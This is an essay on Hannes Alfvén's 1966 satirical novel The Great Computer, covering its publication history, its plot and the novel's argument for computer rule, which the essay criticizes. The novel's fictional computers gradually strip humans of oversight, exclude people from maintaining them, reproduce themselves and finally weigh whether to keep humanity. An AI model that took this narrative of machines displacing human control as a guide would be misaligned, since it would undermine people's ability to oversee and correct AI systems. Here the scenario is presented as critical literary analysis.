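# The Great Computer, Hannes Alfvén's 1966 story of a society run by computers

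## Who wrote The Great Computer, and how it is told

The Great Computer, published in the United States as *The Tale of the Big Computer*, is a short satirical novel that the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. It takes the form of a history book by a scholar in the far future, who explains how computers came to run human society. The scholar describes the process as progress, apart from one catastrophe that killed most of the people alive at the time. The computers gain control without rebelling, as people hand over their calculations, then their offices and their government, because each handover makes life easier.

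Alfvén (1908–1995) was a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. He worked on plasma physics, the study of gases that conduct electricity, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1970. In *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta*, an entry in a dictionary of scientific biography, Peratt describes a man used to being in the minority: a leading American journal rejected his 1939 theory of magnetic storms, and physicists doubted the waves now named after him until 1948, when Enrico Fermi nodded in agreement at a lecture in Chicago. Alfvén also campaigned for disarmament and quarrelled with the Swedish state over energy. His novel treats politicians and administrators with contempt. In 1967, the year after it was published, he denounced Sweden's nuclear research programme, which in his view gave too little money to peaceful fusion power, and left for the Soviet Union and then California.

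### Swedish computers in 1966

Alfvén's first readers knew the computer as a roomful of cabinets. The Swedish word was *datamaskin*, and the English translation often keeps the literal "data machine". Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues (2024), in *Maktens maskiner* ("The machines of power"), a history of computer use in Sweden, show that only the armed forces, large companies and state agencies could afford a computer. Computers mostly did clerical work such as wages, bookkeeping and sales statistics. It was only just becoming possible for them to control a process as it happened. Early examples included directing fighter aircraft, booking seats and running paper machines.

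Sweden in 1966 had almost nothing like the worldwide network in The Great Computer, with its terminal in every home. In the mid-1960s, a Swedish computer held between 4,000 and 40,000 characters in memory, or about twenty printed pages at most. Staff fed in jobs in batches and often waited days for the results. In 1965, one in ten organizations with a computer sent data over the telephone network. The rest usually mailed the tapes or cards, or drove them over if the matter was urgent. Kaijser and colleagues report that even in 1970 the country had 640 modems and no data terminals.

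The story's picture of people waiting on machines had a good deal of basis in fact. Some 5,500 Swedes worked in data processing in 1964, and by the end of the decade about 10,000 women were also punching cards. In 1955 the head of the Swedish engineering academy had predicted that the new machines would need many specialists behind the scenes to plan, program, check and maintain them. Alfvén's narrator presents this work as a love story, in which people tend the computers more devotedly as the computers become more useful.

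Few Swedes were worrying in public about any of this. In *Om datamaskiner*, a magazine article from about the same time, Delin wrote that computers had come to stay and worried mainly about whether the state would buy them from Saab or IBM. The national debate over privacy, jobs and the fragility of computer systems began in the 1970s. By then the word for "computer" in Alfvén's Swedish title was going out of use, since a professor had proposed the shorter *dator* in 1968 and a leading newspaper had adopted it a year later.

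### A story for a five-year-old

The idea came from Alfvén's daughter Inger, also a writer. The artist Anna Lundh tells the story in her 2011 Triple Canopy essay, *The Tale of the Big Computer*. Inger's five-year-old son Gabriel was tired of Winnie the Pooh, and she asked her father for a fairy tale. In his first attempt, two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the future of society in flat, scientific dialogue that no child would have listened to. Inger told him to find another angle. He remembered an old, unsuccessful German novel that looked back on events from the future, borrowed the device, and finished the book in a few summer months.

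The new form removed the dialogue, which Alfvén could not write, and let him use a voice he knew well, that of a scholarly survey.

According to Lundh, Alfvén used a pen name because he had read Orwell and Huxley and disliked how such writers moved between science and invention so that readers could not tell which was which. Publishing as Olof Johannesson kept the novel separate from his scientific papers. The name was a thin disguise, since Olof was his middle name and his father was called Johannes. Bonniers, the Stockholm publisher, released the book in late autumn 1966, and one critic guessed that such a logical author must have come from a computer laboratory. The secret lasted a few weeks, and the publisher was rumoured to have leaked his name to help sales. It lasted longer abroad, where a New York Times reviewer still did not know who Johannesson was in 1968.

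### Editions and titles

Naomi Walford translated the book into English, and three publishers issued her translation under different titles. Victor Gollancz in London published it as *The Great Computer* (1968), with the subtitle *A Vision*. Coward-McCann in New York called it *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1968), which is closer to the Swedish *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen*; *saga* is the ordinary Swedish word for a fairy tale. Award Books published a paperback as *The End of Man?* (1969), which suggests a threat that the narrator would not see. SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* calls the book *The Big Computer* in its running text, but this is almost certainly a slip, since its list of works gives the Gollancz title. A German edition followed in 1970.

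In Sweden, Bonniers added a paperback in 1969, and Nilleditions published an illustrated version in 2016. Another edition appeared in 1986 or 1987. A historian of technology seeking money for a new English edition on the funding site Manifund (2024) lists it as Pilgrim Press, 1987. KTH's news item *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022) gives 1986 for an edition under Alfvén's own name. These are presumably the same book, since neither source lists a second Swedish edition from that decade.

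### A historian with no doubts

Alfvén's narrator, a scholar, is sure that history had a goal and has nearly reached it. In one sentence on the first page, the narrator praises the "perfectly integrated and organized society of today" and dismisses the death of most of humanity as "one appalling disaster".

The narrator's account begins on the young Earth, which was sterile and had no computers, though its geology was already concentrating the minerals they would need. Poets of the narrator's time see this as nature's attempt to produce computers directly. Rock alone could not produce them, so a "lengthy, troublesome detour" through living things became necessary. The narrator treats biology as the prehistory of electronics, with nerves as slow wires and synapses as early transistors. In this account, mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because their nervous systems reacted faster, which put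 them closer to computers. The narrator distinguishes humans from apes by their ability to solve mathematical problems, and finds human greatness in having seen what evolution was for. The narrator concedes that strict history should contain less talk of purpose, but adds that the facts agree with it anyway.

Alfvén rejected this way of thinking in his own science. Peratt quotes him, in a 1988 interview, contrasting observation with fable, in which people try to work out how the gods must have made the world. He was attacking the big bang theory, but the description also fits the narrator's poets well.

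The story also satirizes scholars. The narrator's calendar starts from the first computer's first signal, timed to the microsecond. Later research found a fault in the laboratory clock, so the computer is now said to have started work six microseconds B.C. (Before Computer). Researchers at another laboratory once claimed to have built a computer six months earlier. After a long quarrel, an analysis of the concept "computer" showed that they had built something else, and they admitted it. Out of respect for religious feeling, people in the narrator's day say that engineers "assisted" at the machine's arrival, not that they constructed it.

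### Why did people build cities?

The Nobel Prize Museum, in *Space Waves and a Tale*, calls the book a satire, and in the early chapters nearly all of the satire is aimed at the 1960s. The best example is a dispute about big cities. Historians in the narrator's age have the council minutes and know when each building went up, when it was repaired and when the last occupants left, but they have no idea why anybody wanted it. An attempt to recreate city life for tourists by filling a street with repaired cars ended in panic as soon as the engines started.

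The narrator considers three theories of why people worked in cities. The ignorance theory accepts what the old documents say, that people wanted to work in cities, and concludes that they must have thought conditions were best there. Perhaps they had to be in one room to talk, or perhaps trade was easier. The narrator rejects both reasons. Cities kept growing after telephone and television had made the shared room unnecessary, and what a shop needed most was parking space, which a city could hardly provide. The remaining explanation is stupidity, but the leaders' speeches are full of wisdom and foresight, and the authorities certainly heard the newspapers of the day condemn city life. They promised quieter streets and cleaner air, and both got worse. If the ignorance theory were true, their measures must usually have produced the reverse of what they intended. The narrator finds this preposterous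 and looks for hidden motives.

Supporters of the termite theory point to the love of nature. People of the time hated to do anything unnatural, so they looked for a model among the animals and chose termites, whose society was at least stable. Scents regulate life in a termite colony, and exhaust fumes may have regulated life in the city. According to the pyramid theory, every civilization piles up as much stone as it can. The Egyptians had religious excuses for this urge, and people in the twentieth century had practical ones. Religion may have survived in traffic jams, where people sat for hours in metal boxes, holding a wheel that was possibly a sacred symbol and calling on the divine powers popular at the time.

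The joke depends on the reader recognizing the explanation that the narrator rejects. Rejecting it also contradicts the narrator's own earlier argument, though Alfvén may or may not have intended this. A few pages earlier, the narrator presents the Sociological Complexity Theorem, a fictional proof that human brains are too slow to organize a changing society, so reforms arrive too late and generally increase the chaos. Anyone who believed the theorem would expect city planners to fail in exactly the way the narrator now calls preposterous. The narrator is a well-read historian who is courteous to all parties, but whose reasoning needs checking.

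The case against cities also needs checking. The narrator considers meetings and shops as reasons to live near other people, but overlooks the wide choice of employers.

The narrator gives no verdict, noting only that the ignorance theory has lately been gaining support. The narrator attributes this to a new habit of belittling human achievement, and finds the habit natural given the revolutionary event about to take place.

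### Is the narrator a computer?

Lundh thinks the narrator is a computer. She finds this obvious from the closing pages, where supercomputers are working out whether to keep human beings at all. The historian on Manifund reads the book the same way. The Alfvéns' plans for an opera lend this reading some support. Hannes and Inger drafted an outline of the libretto with a column headed "Olof Johannesson", and the part was to go to a synthetic voice, "unreal" and "unengaged". But the composer loved electronic sound and might have wanted a machine as his only soloist whatever the novel implied.

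The prose leaves open whether the narrator is a human or a computer. The narrator describes "man" from the outside, in a kindly, appraising tone, and concedes that his brain makes a fairly serviceable computer. But the narrator also says "we" of those who have toured the ruined cities and tried to imagine living in one of the little cells, which sounds like a person, or a machine that has learned to write like one. SF Encyclopedia describes the history as the work of a computer "or perhaps" of a human. Leif Handberg of KTH, who initiated a later opera, told Andersson (2023), in *The nuclear reactor that turned into an opera stage*, that the reader does not know which it is.

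Handberg's reading is more convincing. Alfvén could have identified the narrator in half a line, yet even Lundh has to infer from the ending that it is a computer. Her inference is too quick, because a human who had fully accepted the computers' view of humanity could have written every word. That would be, if anything, more disturbing than a computer vainly praising its own kind.

### The story in order

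The narrator calls the time since the first computer the symbiotic age, because people and computers need each other, and everything earlier the pre-computer age.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pre-computer age | Earth forms and life evolves as far as humans, who discover electricity, build cities and fight world wars. |
| Year zero | The first computer starts work in a small laboratory during a world war. |
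| Symbiotic age, before the disaster | Computers take over calculation and routine work. A home terminal, the teletotal, comes into use, and computers reshape schools, courts, medicine and government. A wrist unit, the minitotal, and a nerve implant, the neurototal, bind people more closely to the network. |
| The Great Disaster | The network fails everywhere at once, and most people die. |
| Symbiotic age, after the disaster | Survivors rebuild with the help of archives and museums. Computers learn to repair and reproduce themselves. |
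| The narrator's present | The symbiotic age is ending, and the supercomputers are considering whether to keep people. |

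## How computers come to run firms, courts and government

People in the story first come to trust computers because they are good at arithmetic. A hundred picked accountants, with the best calculating machines available, compete against a single computer on a long calculation. The computer finishes before they are halfway, and their answer turns out to be wrong. Mathematicians then use computers to revise tables that had taken centuries to work out, and are soon queueing for time on the machines. Businesses hand over their bookkeeping and stock control, and factories let computers run their machinery. At this stage computers only carry out work that people have chosen, and in a company the managing director does the choosing.

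### The company manager

According to the narrator, managers mostly guessed before they had computers. Nobody could work out in advance the consequences of closing a department or buying a machine, so a manager who guessed right was considered astute and one who guessed wrong went bankrupt. With a computer, the manager proposes several courses of action and the computer calculates the profit or loss from each. In Alfvén's example, the three options bring a loss, a small gain and a large profit, and the manager's duty is to choose the most profitable one.

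The narrator says managers could be sure the computer was right, then adds in brackets that they had to be, because the calculation was far too complex to check. The manager only has to see which of three numbers is highest, which a computer can do in under a microsecond. Managers who are away on business or on holiday start leaving the choice to the computer. It already sends the control signals to the automated factory, so it can choose a course and carry it out before the manager hears of it.

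Managers no longer have to make decisions, so they are supposed to think about the future, which means keeping up with new technology and changing markets. There is far too much for them to read, so computers sort the articles, then go through the machinery catalogues, select what might suit the factory and work out the financial consequences. They also follow the prices of raw materials. Once computers do a firm's buying, human salespeople can no longer win orders through charm, so the sellers need computers too. Eventually the computers draw up the proposals themselves and start whatever measures they calculate are necessary. The managers still go on business trips, on the grounds that "there must be moderation in all things, even in automation".

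Computers take over in four steps. First, the computer gives advice. Second, people trust the advice because they cannot check it. Third, the computer begins to act on its own advice. Fourth, people keep the right to overrule it but have no practical way to do so. Each step makes sense once the previous one has happened. A manager who insisted on deciding personally would be slower than the competition and would have only the computer's figures to go on. The sales department adds pressure, because once one firm has computers, its suppliers have to install their own.

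The example is persuasive partly because Alfvén makes the forecasts always right and profit the only thing a decision has to take into account. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered a harder case, a bottle factory run by a program that aims only at maximum output. The owner may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that people can in theory criticize what a machine does, but may not understand it until it is too late for criticism to help. He concluded that human understanding had to develop as fast as the machines' performance. Alfvén's narrator also starts from the difference in speed between people and machines, but concludes that people can stop trying to understand.

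### Schools, courts and health factories

The teletotal, which combines telephone, radio and three-dimensional television, brings the computers into every home. Board members use it to attend meetings from their armchairs, and a central computer merges their images into a picture of a boardroom where everyone looks interested, even those who are dozing. Shops close because a record of a shop's whole stock now fits into about four cubic inches of computer memory. Customers press a button, a conveyor brings the goods along a laser beam, and a central computer debits the account. People no longer need to live near work or shops, so the cities empty.

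Taped lectures and teaching machines next replace teachers in schools, and students take examinations by pressing buttons. Reformers then realize that pupils need not remember what they can look up at any time. Courses are gradually dropped until the "nullity school" teaches practically nothing, and compulsory schooling ends. Children are free to learn anything or nothing. The narrator considers this democratic, since it closes the gap between people who know things and people who do not. The change also leaves few people able to check a computer's work, because checking requires some knowledge that did not come from the computer.

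Courts turn to computers because new laws arrive so fast that the law books would need revising every month or so. Officials feed the laws into judicial computers, and the police feed in the evidence. About a second later, a punched card comes out with the sentence. Convicted people may appeal on the ground that the computer has a wiring or coding error. They receive every wiring diagram, all the coding records and a paper tape of the whole computation. One indefensible error anywhere in the mile-long tapes is enough for a retrial.

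This right of appeal is hard to use, despite its full disclosure and low bar. A mile of punched tape, at the usual ten characters to the inch, holds more than 600,000 characters, about as many as a novel, all in code. The defendant has no lawyer, because the computers have made lawyers unnecessary. The task also gets harder over time, because laws no longer have to be simple enough for lawyers to follow and can be as intricate as anyone likes now that only computers apply them.

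Police work depends on the minitotal, a small teletotal that people wear in place of a wristwatch. Wearers can block calls, but an emergency link to the nearest radio station stays open so that rescuers can find them. The link also shows where everyone is. The law then makes the minitotal compulsory, and an alarm sounds if anyone tries to take it off. The police can therefore list everyone who was at the scene of any crime. The narrator is relieved that no dictator ever had such a device, and sees no risk in its introduction because a perfect democracy introduced it.

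The minitotal also lets computers predict who is likely to commit a crime. A psychological computer tests the whole population at intervals and tests anyone with abnormal tendencies more often. If the results indicate a high risk of crime, the authorities intern the person for treatment and daily tests until the risk has gone. The narrator remarks that internment does not commit the suspect in any way. Convicted people have their miles of tape, but the narrator mentions no appeal for internees. An internee could not easily show that the prediction was wrong, because committing no crime in custody would look like evidence that the treatment had worked. Offences of each kind become rarer, but the number of kinds grows so fast that total crime rises, and the legal system needs more computers.

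Automation goes furthest in health care, where there are no doctors left. The narrator is proud that no patient dies through a doctor's carelessness any more. An attachment to the minitotal, the hygitotal, measures temperature, pulse and blood pressure all day and reports any change to a computer. Patients then enter a health factory on a conveyor belt, which runs faster as techniques improve. Automatic needles take samples, a loudspeaker plays soothing music and cheerful remarks, computer-guided scalpels operate, and a sewing machine closes the wound. If the patient dies, a second belt leads to a crematorium, where the relatives collect an urn and three portions of earth, hygienically packed in plastic.

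Alfvén still gives these systems real advantages. The hygitotal catches illness early, calls an ambulance after an accident and warns people who have been near an infectious patient. People in the story accept the wrist unit because it helps in emergencies, and the courts and the police then find further uses for it.

### The government approves its own abolition

Politicians, including the ministers, resist being replaced by computers for longer than managers do. The narrator says that by this time technology and bureaucracy bring about all the important changes, while the parties cling to outdated ideologies. The government only has to find compromises between interest groups, and computers do that better. Industry provides the precedent, since firms run best when the manager handles only public relations.

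Technicians then propose a new computer to reorganize the administration, which would sit between parliament, the civil service and certain other computers. The ministers approve the plan, but they cannot tell from the wiring diagram that it will take away their power. The narrator says the technicians never get the chance to explain this in detail. When the ministers find out what they have signed, they try to take back power, but none of them can program a computer.

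Unlike the manager, who gladly gives up one decision at a time, the ministers never agree to give up anything. Their loss of power is the nearest thing to a coup in the story's account of the handover, and people carry it out, using a document the ministers cannot read.

The ministers are given a ceremonial role as consolation. They may sign their names once on each mile of the new computer's tape, and may travel the country making speeches about its wise measures. The computer stands in a gilt frame under a large gilt crown, with the inscription "H. M. Government Machine". Other computers later take over its work, and the gilded case is left empty except for a punch that produces tape for the ministers to sign. The case ends up among the ruins of the abandoned city, where some tourist guides still point it out.

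Parliament meanwhile grows, because members meet by teletotal, so the size of a chamber no longer limits their number, and people are reluctant to turn good candidates away. People then decide that elections are undemocratic, because they give the winners more power than everyone else. Under the Complete Freedom Democracy, which is meant to solve this, every citizen is a member of parliament. All may speak, but they do so on many channels at once, so few have much of an audience. After the speeches, the teletotal rings in every home to call the country to vote.

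Most citizens have no idea how to vote on measures that have taken even the computers a long time to prepare. To help them, a new rule makes the proposal that the computers judge best Proposal No. 1 every time. Somebody then invents the automatic voter to spare people the bell. It is an attachment to the teletotal that votes yes to No. 1 and no to the rest. Anyone who claims to understand a bill better than the computers may switch it off and vote for No. 2 or No. 3 without penalty. The narrator fairly points out that members of the old parliaments seldom dared to vote against their party. But one person's vote doesn't change the result, so to defeat Proposal No. 1, a citizen from the nullity school would have to find the flaw in it and then persuade half the country to switch off too, over a channel that hardly anyone is watching.

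The last of the three devices, the neurototal, is a pea-sized implant in a nerve. It exchanges signals with the wearer's minitotal by radio, so the wearer can send thoughts to the network and receive news as if through an extra sense. Without it, a thought has to become speech, then sound, then an electrical signal before a computer can receive it, which the narrator finds irrational. Critics fear a kind of thought censorship. The narrator dismisses this fear with the argument used for the automatic voter, that anyone can switch the device off. The implant spreads slowly because people need long training to use it well.

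### The Sociological Complexity Theorem

The narrator justifies all of this by arguing that only computers are fast enough to organize a society whose technology keeps changing. People want a society stable enough to avoid war and progressive enough to keep improving their lives. To organize one, somebody has to study conditions, decide on measures and carry them out. This can be done slowly in a society that never changes, but where technology keeps changing, conditions are different by the time the measures take effect, and the measures often make matters worse. A single brain is too slow to keep up. Many brains together might be fast enough in principle, but they have to communicate by speech and writing, which takes more time the larger the organization is.

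The narrator's argument is about delay. A response to a change in society fits the situation only if it takes effect before conditions change much again. The narrator gives the example of a weather forecast for three days ahead that takes more than three days to calculate. Governments, the narrator says, take at least five years to notice a change and another five to act on it, so official measures come about ten years late.

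The weather example has a real history. During the First World War the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a six-hour change in air pressure by hand. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, it took him six weeks and the answer was badly wrong. He imagined a hall of 64,000 human "computers" keeping pace with the weather under a conductor with coloured lights, much like the theorem's large number of brains working together. In 1950 an American team used the early computer ENIAC to make 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute, according to Lynch's *Weather and climate forecasting*. *The Meteorological Auto Code (MAC) and Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) at SMHI* (Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2016) reports that an institute in Alfvén's own city, Stockholm, produced the world's first operational numerical forecast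 in 1954.

The theorem also explains why the story needs the compulsory minitotal and the automatic voter. A faster computer would not help a government that still took five years to learn what had happened and five more to pass a measure. The minitotal shortens the first delay, and the automatic voter shortens the second. If the narrator's argument is right, a government needs constant surveillance and automatic consent to keep up.

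The narrator says a detailed account of the theorem and its proofs would go beyond the scope of the book, but later praises the proof as one of the finest scientific achievements of its age. He supports the theorem with only an analogy and some unsourced figures. Even if the ten-year figure were correct, delay alone would not make a measure harmful. A sewer built ten years late is still useful if people still live in the town. Delay does harm when conditions have reversed in the meantime, and the narrator never shows that they usually do.

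The argument also does not fully support the conclusion. It leaves open the possibility that many brains could organize society if they could communicate quickly enough, and the narrator says the neurototal connects brains "far more efficiently with one another". Someone should then have checked whether the theorem still held, but nobody in the story does.

Weather is an imperfect comparison too. Lynch explains that small errors in the starting observations grow until a forecast is useless after some days, and faster computing cannot remove this limit. Forecasters partly compensate by running many forecasts from slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities, whereas the narrator's computers report a single profit figure. People may also act differently after hearing a forecast about themselves, while a weather forecast does not change the weather.

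Economists have treated slow government as a serious problem without concluding that it needs a faster decision-maker. Milton Friedman argued that government attempts to steady the economy work with long and variable delays and can worsen the swings they are meant to correct. *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* discusses his work on these delays together with his answer, which was to have policy follow rules. A government that follows a fixed rule does not have to diagnose every change before it acts, so its slowness matters less.

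A more damaging objection is that computers speed up the changes they have to manage. The narrator reports that society develops much more quickly once the government has gone. Suppose that conditions last five years and the government needs ten to respond. Computers cut the response to one year. If they also make society change ten times as fast, conditions last only six months, and the response still takes twice as long as it should. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) allow for a similar effect in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, an economic analysis of how AI moves decisions towards a centre, in which machines multiply the contingencies that other machines must consider. This does not refute the theorem, since computers might improve faster than society speeds up. But the narrator gives no reason to think they must, so the theorem is not the mathematical certainty it is supposed to be.

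### Does a society need an organizer?

The theorem assumes that somebody or something must understand society as a whole in order to run it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) denied this, though he agreed with much of the rest. Hayek saw the economic problem as one of rapid adaptation to change, and argued that no central board could gather the necessary knowledge because it exists only in scattered pieces. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a surplus stock or a half-empty ship. He concluded that decisions should stay with the people on the spot, and that prices can coordinate them, so that the system adapts without anyone analysing the whole. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

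If Hayek is right, the theorem's conclusion does not follow from its premise, because a complex society need not be chaotic even if no group of people can follow every change in it. His essay also casts doubt on the manager example. Alfvén's manager seems to know nothing about the firm that the computer does not, whereas the managers Hayek describes struggle daily to keep costs down, using knowledge of their own that never enters the statistics.

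Hayek would not have blamed the manager for trusting a figure without understanding it, since the users of tin do the same. He quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's remark that civilization advances as people perform more operations without thinking about them. But each user of tin still decides how to respond to the price, while the manager ends up with no decision to make.

The narrator could reply that the scattered knowledge Hayek describes can be gathered. The teletotal records every purchase, and the minitotal every wearer's movements and state of mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that real AI also weakens the reasons for leaving decisions to local managers, because it can put into transferable form what only local people used to know and can process far more information than any head office could before. Their examples include Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose shops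 were already following a computer system's instructions in the 1980s on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, the economist Goldfarb answers that AI can also give local managers knowledge that only head offices used to have. A restaurant owner with the same AI could do the forecasting that once took a head office, and would have less need of one. So computers can weaken Hayek's objection without making central control inevitable.

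A better reply is that Hayek's essay is about the use of resources, and the narrator's worst examples of human failure are mostly about other problems. Prices do not end an arms race, and on their own they do little about exhaust fumes. Such problems need agreement, and people can die when agreement is slow. The narrator's computers help to end war by forecasting the outcome of conflicts, so that the side that would have lost can settle beforehand. The computers make some bad mistakes at first, but the idea is reasonable, and here speed and calculation could achieve something that a market cannot.

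That argument supports using computers to forecast and negotiate, but it leaves open who decides what a good settlement is. Hayek wrote that only individuals know how much their various ends matter to them, and voting is one of the few ways they can tell others. In the Complete Freedom Democracy, the computers rank the proposals, and the automatic voter sends the same ranking back to them as the will of the people.

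## The collapse, the self-building computers and the question of keeping people

By the time of the Great Disaster, computers run production, transport and government all over the world, and the narrator calls this the happiest period up to then. One day the teletotal stops working. This has happened once or twice before, so nobody worries. It comes back on, reports faults in various places, shows some confused pictures and stops again. People who order food receive the usual acknowledgement but no food. The teletotal comes back once more, reports a fault in the laser beams that guide the conveyors, then stops for good. The light and heating go off too. The same thing happens in every country at almost the same moment. At first people joke about it with their neighbours. Within about forty-eight hours they are hungry and thirsty, and those in cold countries are shivering.

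Hardly anything is broken. Alfvén compares the society to a body whose brain has stopped working while its muscles and blood are still sound. The factories have no electricity, and the power stations that could supply it need signals from computers that have no current. People disconnect the automatic controls and get a few generators and factories going. The factories soon run out of raw materials, which come from factories that are still idle, and then the power stations stop because nobody is making spare parts. To restart any part of the system, people need most of the rest to be running already. They also need to know where to begin, and only the computers ever had an overview of the whole system.

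Most of the population dies within a year. People have the best chance in the tropics, where they can live on fruit. Elsewhere survival depends largely on having a hobby such as gardening, fishing or hunting, because factories had replaced most farms and the remaining farms cannot work without power. People raid museums for axes, including flint ones. Of the space colonies, only the base on Mars survives, because the disaster happens just after a delivery of supplies. Deliveries come about every two years, when Mars and Earth are close together.

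The survivors' greatest obstacle is ignorance. Earlier generations had moved their knowledge into computer memories, which nobody can read without electricity, and even with power, people struggle to get anything useful out of the computers. The reformers had stopped teaching pupils what they could look up, assuming that the information would always be available. The survivors have to learn again from museums and rubbish dumps. They repair old bicycles, put to sea in pleasure boats and study dead machines to work out how they ran. A few surviving computer experts set up schools, and eventually people get the computers working again.

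### Four explanations and no verdict

Historians in the narrator's time agree only on the background. People had put the whole world's production under a few central computers to make it more efficient. Such an elaborate system tends to oscillate, with each correction causing a new disturbance. Experts had studied this danger and generally believed they had it under control. Nobody knows what set off the collapse, because the chaos afterwards destroyed the evidence.

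One theory of the collapse is that a central computer sent out a faulty signal that disrupted the electricity supply, and the computer then lost the power it needed to send a correction. Another is that the collapse began with a small fault at the edge of the network. Central computers normally handled such faults by taking other computers off their usual work to help with the calculations, and this time they may have taken the ones that controlled the power supply.

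Many people in the story look for a deeper cause of the collapse among the officials in charge of reorganization. With the computers' help, the officials had "organized out" factory workers, clerks, intellectuals, managers and governments, and their own departments had grown each time. Once only organizers, programmers and maintenance staff were left, the organizers could justify their jobs only by organizing one another out. The narrator compares them to castaways who have run out of food. Each knows that somebody will have to start the cannibalism, and that anyone who objects is likely to be eaten first. Factions formed, and since whoever held the central computers would win, they prepared by centralizing the factories even further. Then they attacked each other's computers with control signals and wrecked the network in a fight that may have lasted less than a second.

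The remaining explanation is Parkinson's Law, a 1950s satire by the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson, who argued that officials multiply whether or not there is work for them. In the narrator's version, officials mainly want their departments to grow, because growth brings promotions, and the less real work a department has, the faster it can grow. The growth has to stop when everybody is an official. People who accept the theory call the collapse "the bureaucratic disaster". The theory might explain why the society was heading for trouble, but not why the lights went out everywhere at once.

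The narrator says that nobody has proved what caused the disaster, but some summaries of the book are more definite. SF Encyclopedia attributes it to "human intervention", and Lundh blames a small human error that set off a chain reaction. The narrator encourages such readings by becoming more certain without any new evidence. At first, bureaucracy is one theory among several. In the next chapter it is still unproved, but "the mere idea" is enough to put people on their guard. Later, the narrator gives "the bureaucratic catastrophe" as the reason computers must run everything vital. By the final chapter, the narrator states as fact that the human lust for power caused the disaster.

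### Taking people out

The survivors first automate computer maintenance because a larger share of computers than of people has come through the disaster, leaving too few staff to service them. This proves easier than expected, and each computer gets a maintenance unit that finds faults and orders new parts. People then wonder why nobody did this before. They discover an old bill proposing it, which never passed, and conclude that officials blocked it to keep their hold over the computers. They reason that the network might have kept going if the bill had passed, because computers never panic. To prevent another disaster, they decide to remove people entirely from the vital functions of society.

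The engineers who help to build computers might also panic, or go on strike to gain power. A computer that builds other computers solves only part of the problem, because engineers still have to build that computer. The survivors avoid this by linking about a hundred of their most advanced computers into a supercomputer. It controls the supply of raw materials from the mines, builds a hundred more computers and links them into another supercomputer, which can do the same. The narrator compares this step to the origin of life.

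The events of the story weaken the argument about maintenance. The computers were undamaged when the network failed and would have worked perfectly if anyone had started them. They needed electricity and signals rather than repairs, and a maintenance unit would also have needed electricity. Excluding people makes sense if factions of officials caused the collapse, but it would not prevent a repeat if the cause was a computer that sent a faulty signal or took the wrong machines off their work. There would also be nobody to disconnect the controls and start again by hand.

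A precaution against an unproven cause can be reasonable when it would do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, but removing people could do great harm. They were the only part of the old society that could start again without the rest, and they rebuilt it while the computers stood idle. Giving each region its own power supply and controls would be safer, and would address centralization, the one cause that all the historians accept. The new society begins with less concentrated power, but nobody makes that a rule, and the supercomputers later control all production and communications.

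Real engineers have been tempted by the same remedy. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described designers who consider the human operator unreliable and want to eliminate the job. She replied that designers also make serious errors, and that they leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018) quotes her paper at length. In Alfvén's story, the leftover task is rebuilding civilization. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes Bainbridge's point further, arguing that variability in human performance is an asset and that safety measures themselves depend on it. Alfvén's survivors are a good fictional example, since they live by skills that their efficient society had kept only as hobbies.

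### Dogs, brains and souls

The narrator also thinks that computers should be in charge because they are cleverer, as measured by the coefficient of combination. This has replaced the intelligence quotient and applies to both brains and computers. It covers how many combinations they can make from incoming signals, how well they recognize combinations already in memory, and how far these lead to action. It also covers the ability to act on old memories unprompted, which people used to call initiative. The narrator calls the precise definition complicated and does not give it. The earliest computers scored lower than a dog, which is hopeless at arithmetic but can follow a trail. A single modern computer scores between a dog and a person, and a supercomputer scores higher than a person.

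This comparison is not quite fair, because it sets a hundred or more linked computers against one brain. The narrator gives no coefficient for brains linked by the neurototal, and leaves the implant out because it changes only the connection, not the brain itself. But better connections are also what make a supercomputer cleverer than the computers in it.

Brains had another advantage, which scientists in the story trace to psychocyclic (PSC) circuits, loops of nerves that partly keep themselves going and seem to be involved in judgement, meaning and initiative. Once scientists understand the loops, computers get them too. A computer with some PSC circuits needs less programming, but one with too many abandons calculations halfway or starts long, usually worthless ones that nobody asked for. Computers that write poetry or compose music therefore have plenty of them, while computers that run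 important organizations should have none. The narrator does not seem to notice that this leaves the computers running society without the circuits linked to judgement.

The PSC circuits also undermine the old belief that people are superior to computers because only people have souls. People had likewise felt free to kill animals that they thought had no souls. Some people welcome the discovery of the circuits as proof of human superiority, but computers then acquire them too. Anyone who located the soul in the circuits must now either accept that computers may have one or claim that souls need protoplasm, which sounds uncomfortably materialistic. The narrator wonders why a soul would choose a human body when a supercomputer is more intelligent and more moral.

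Alfvén mocks people who choose a test for the soul because they expect to be the only ones to pass it. The satire doesn't depend on whether his computers feel anything. A copied circuit might reproduce a feeling or only the behaviour that goes with it, and the narrator cannot tell which.

### Do computers want power?

According to the narrator, the human brain evolved as a weapon. Cunning helped people survive, but they did not evolve to put society's interests before their own, so those who gained power used it to get more. Computers were first built to solve problems. They never needed power over others, because they could always count on electricity and maintenance and needed nothing else. The narrator concludes that computers are morally superior to people.

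Researchers still make this argument. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a close version of it in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct or the accompanying urge to dominate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that people select AI for being useful, which makes it the opposite of selfish.

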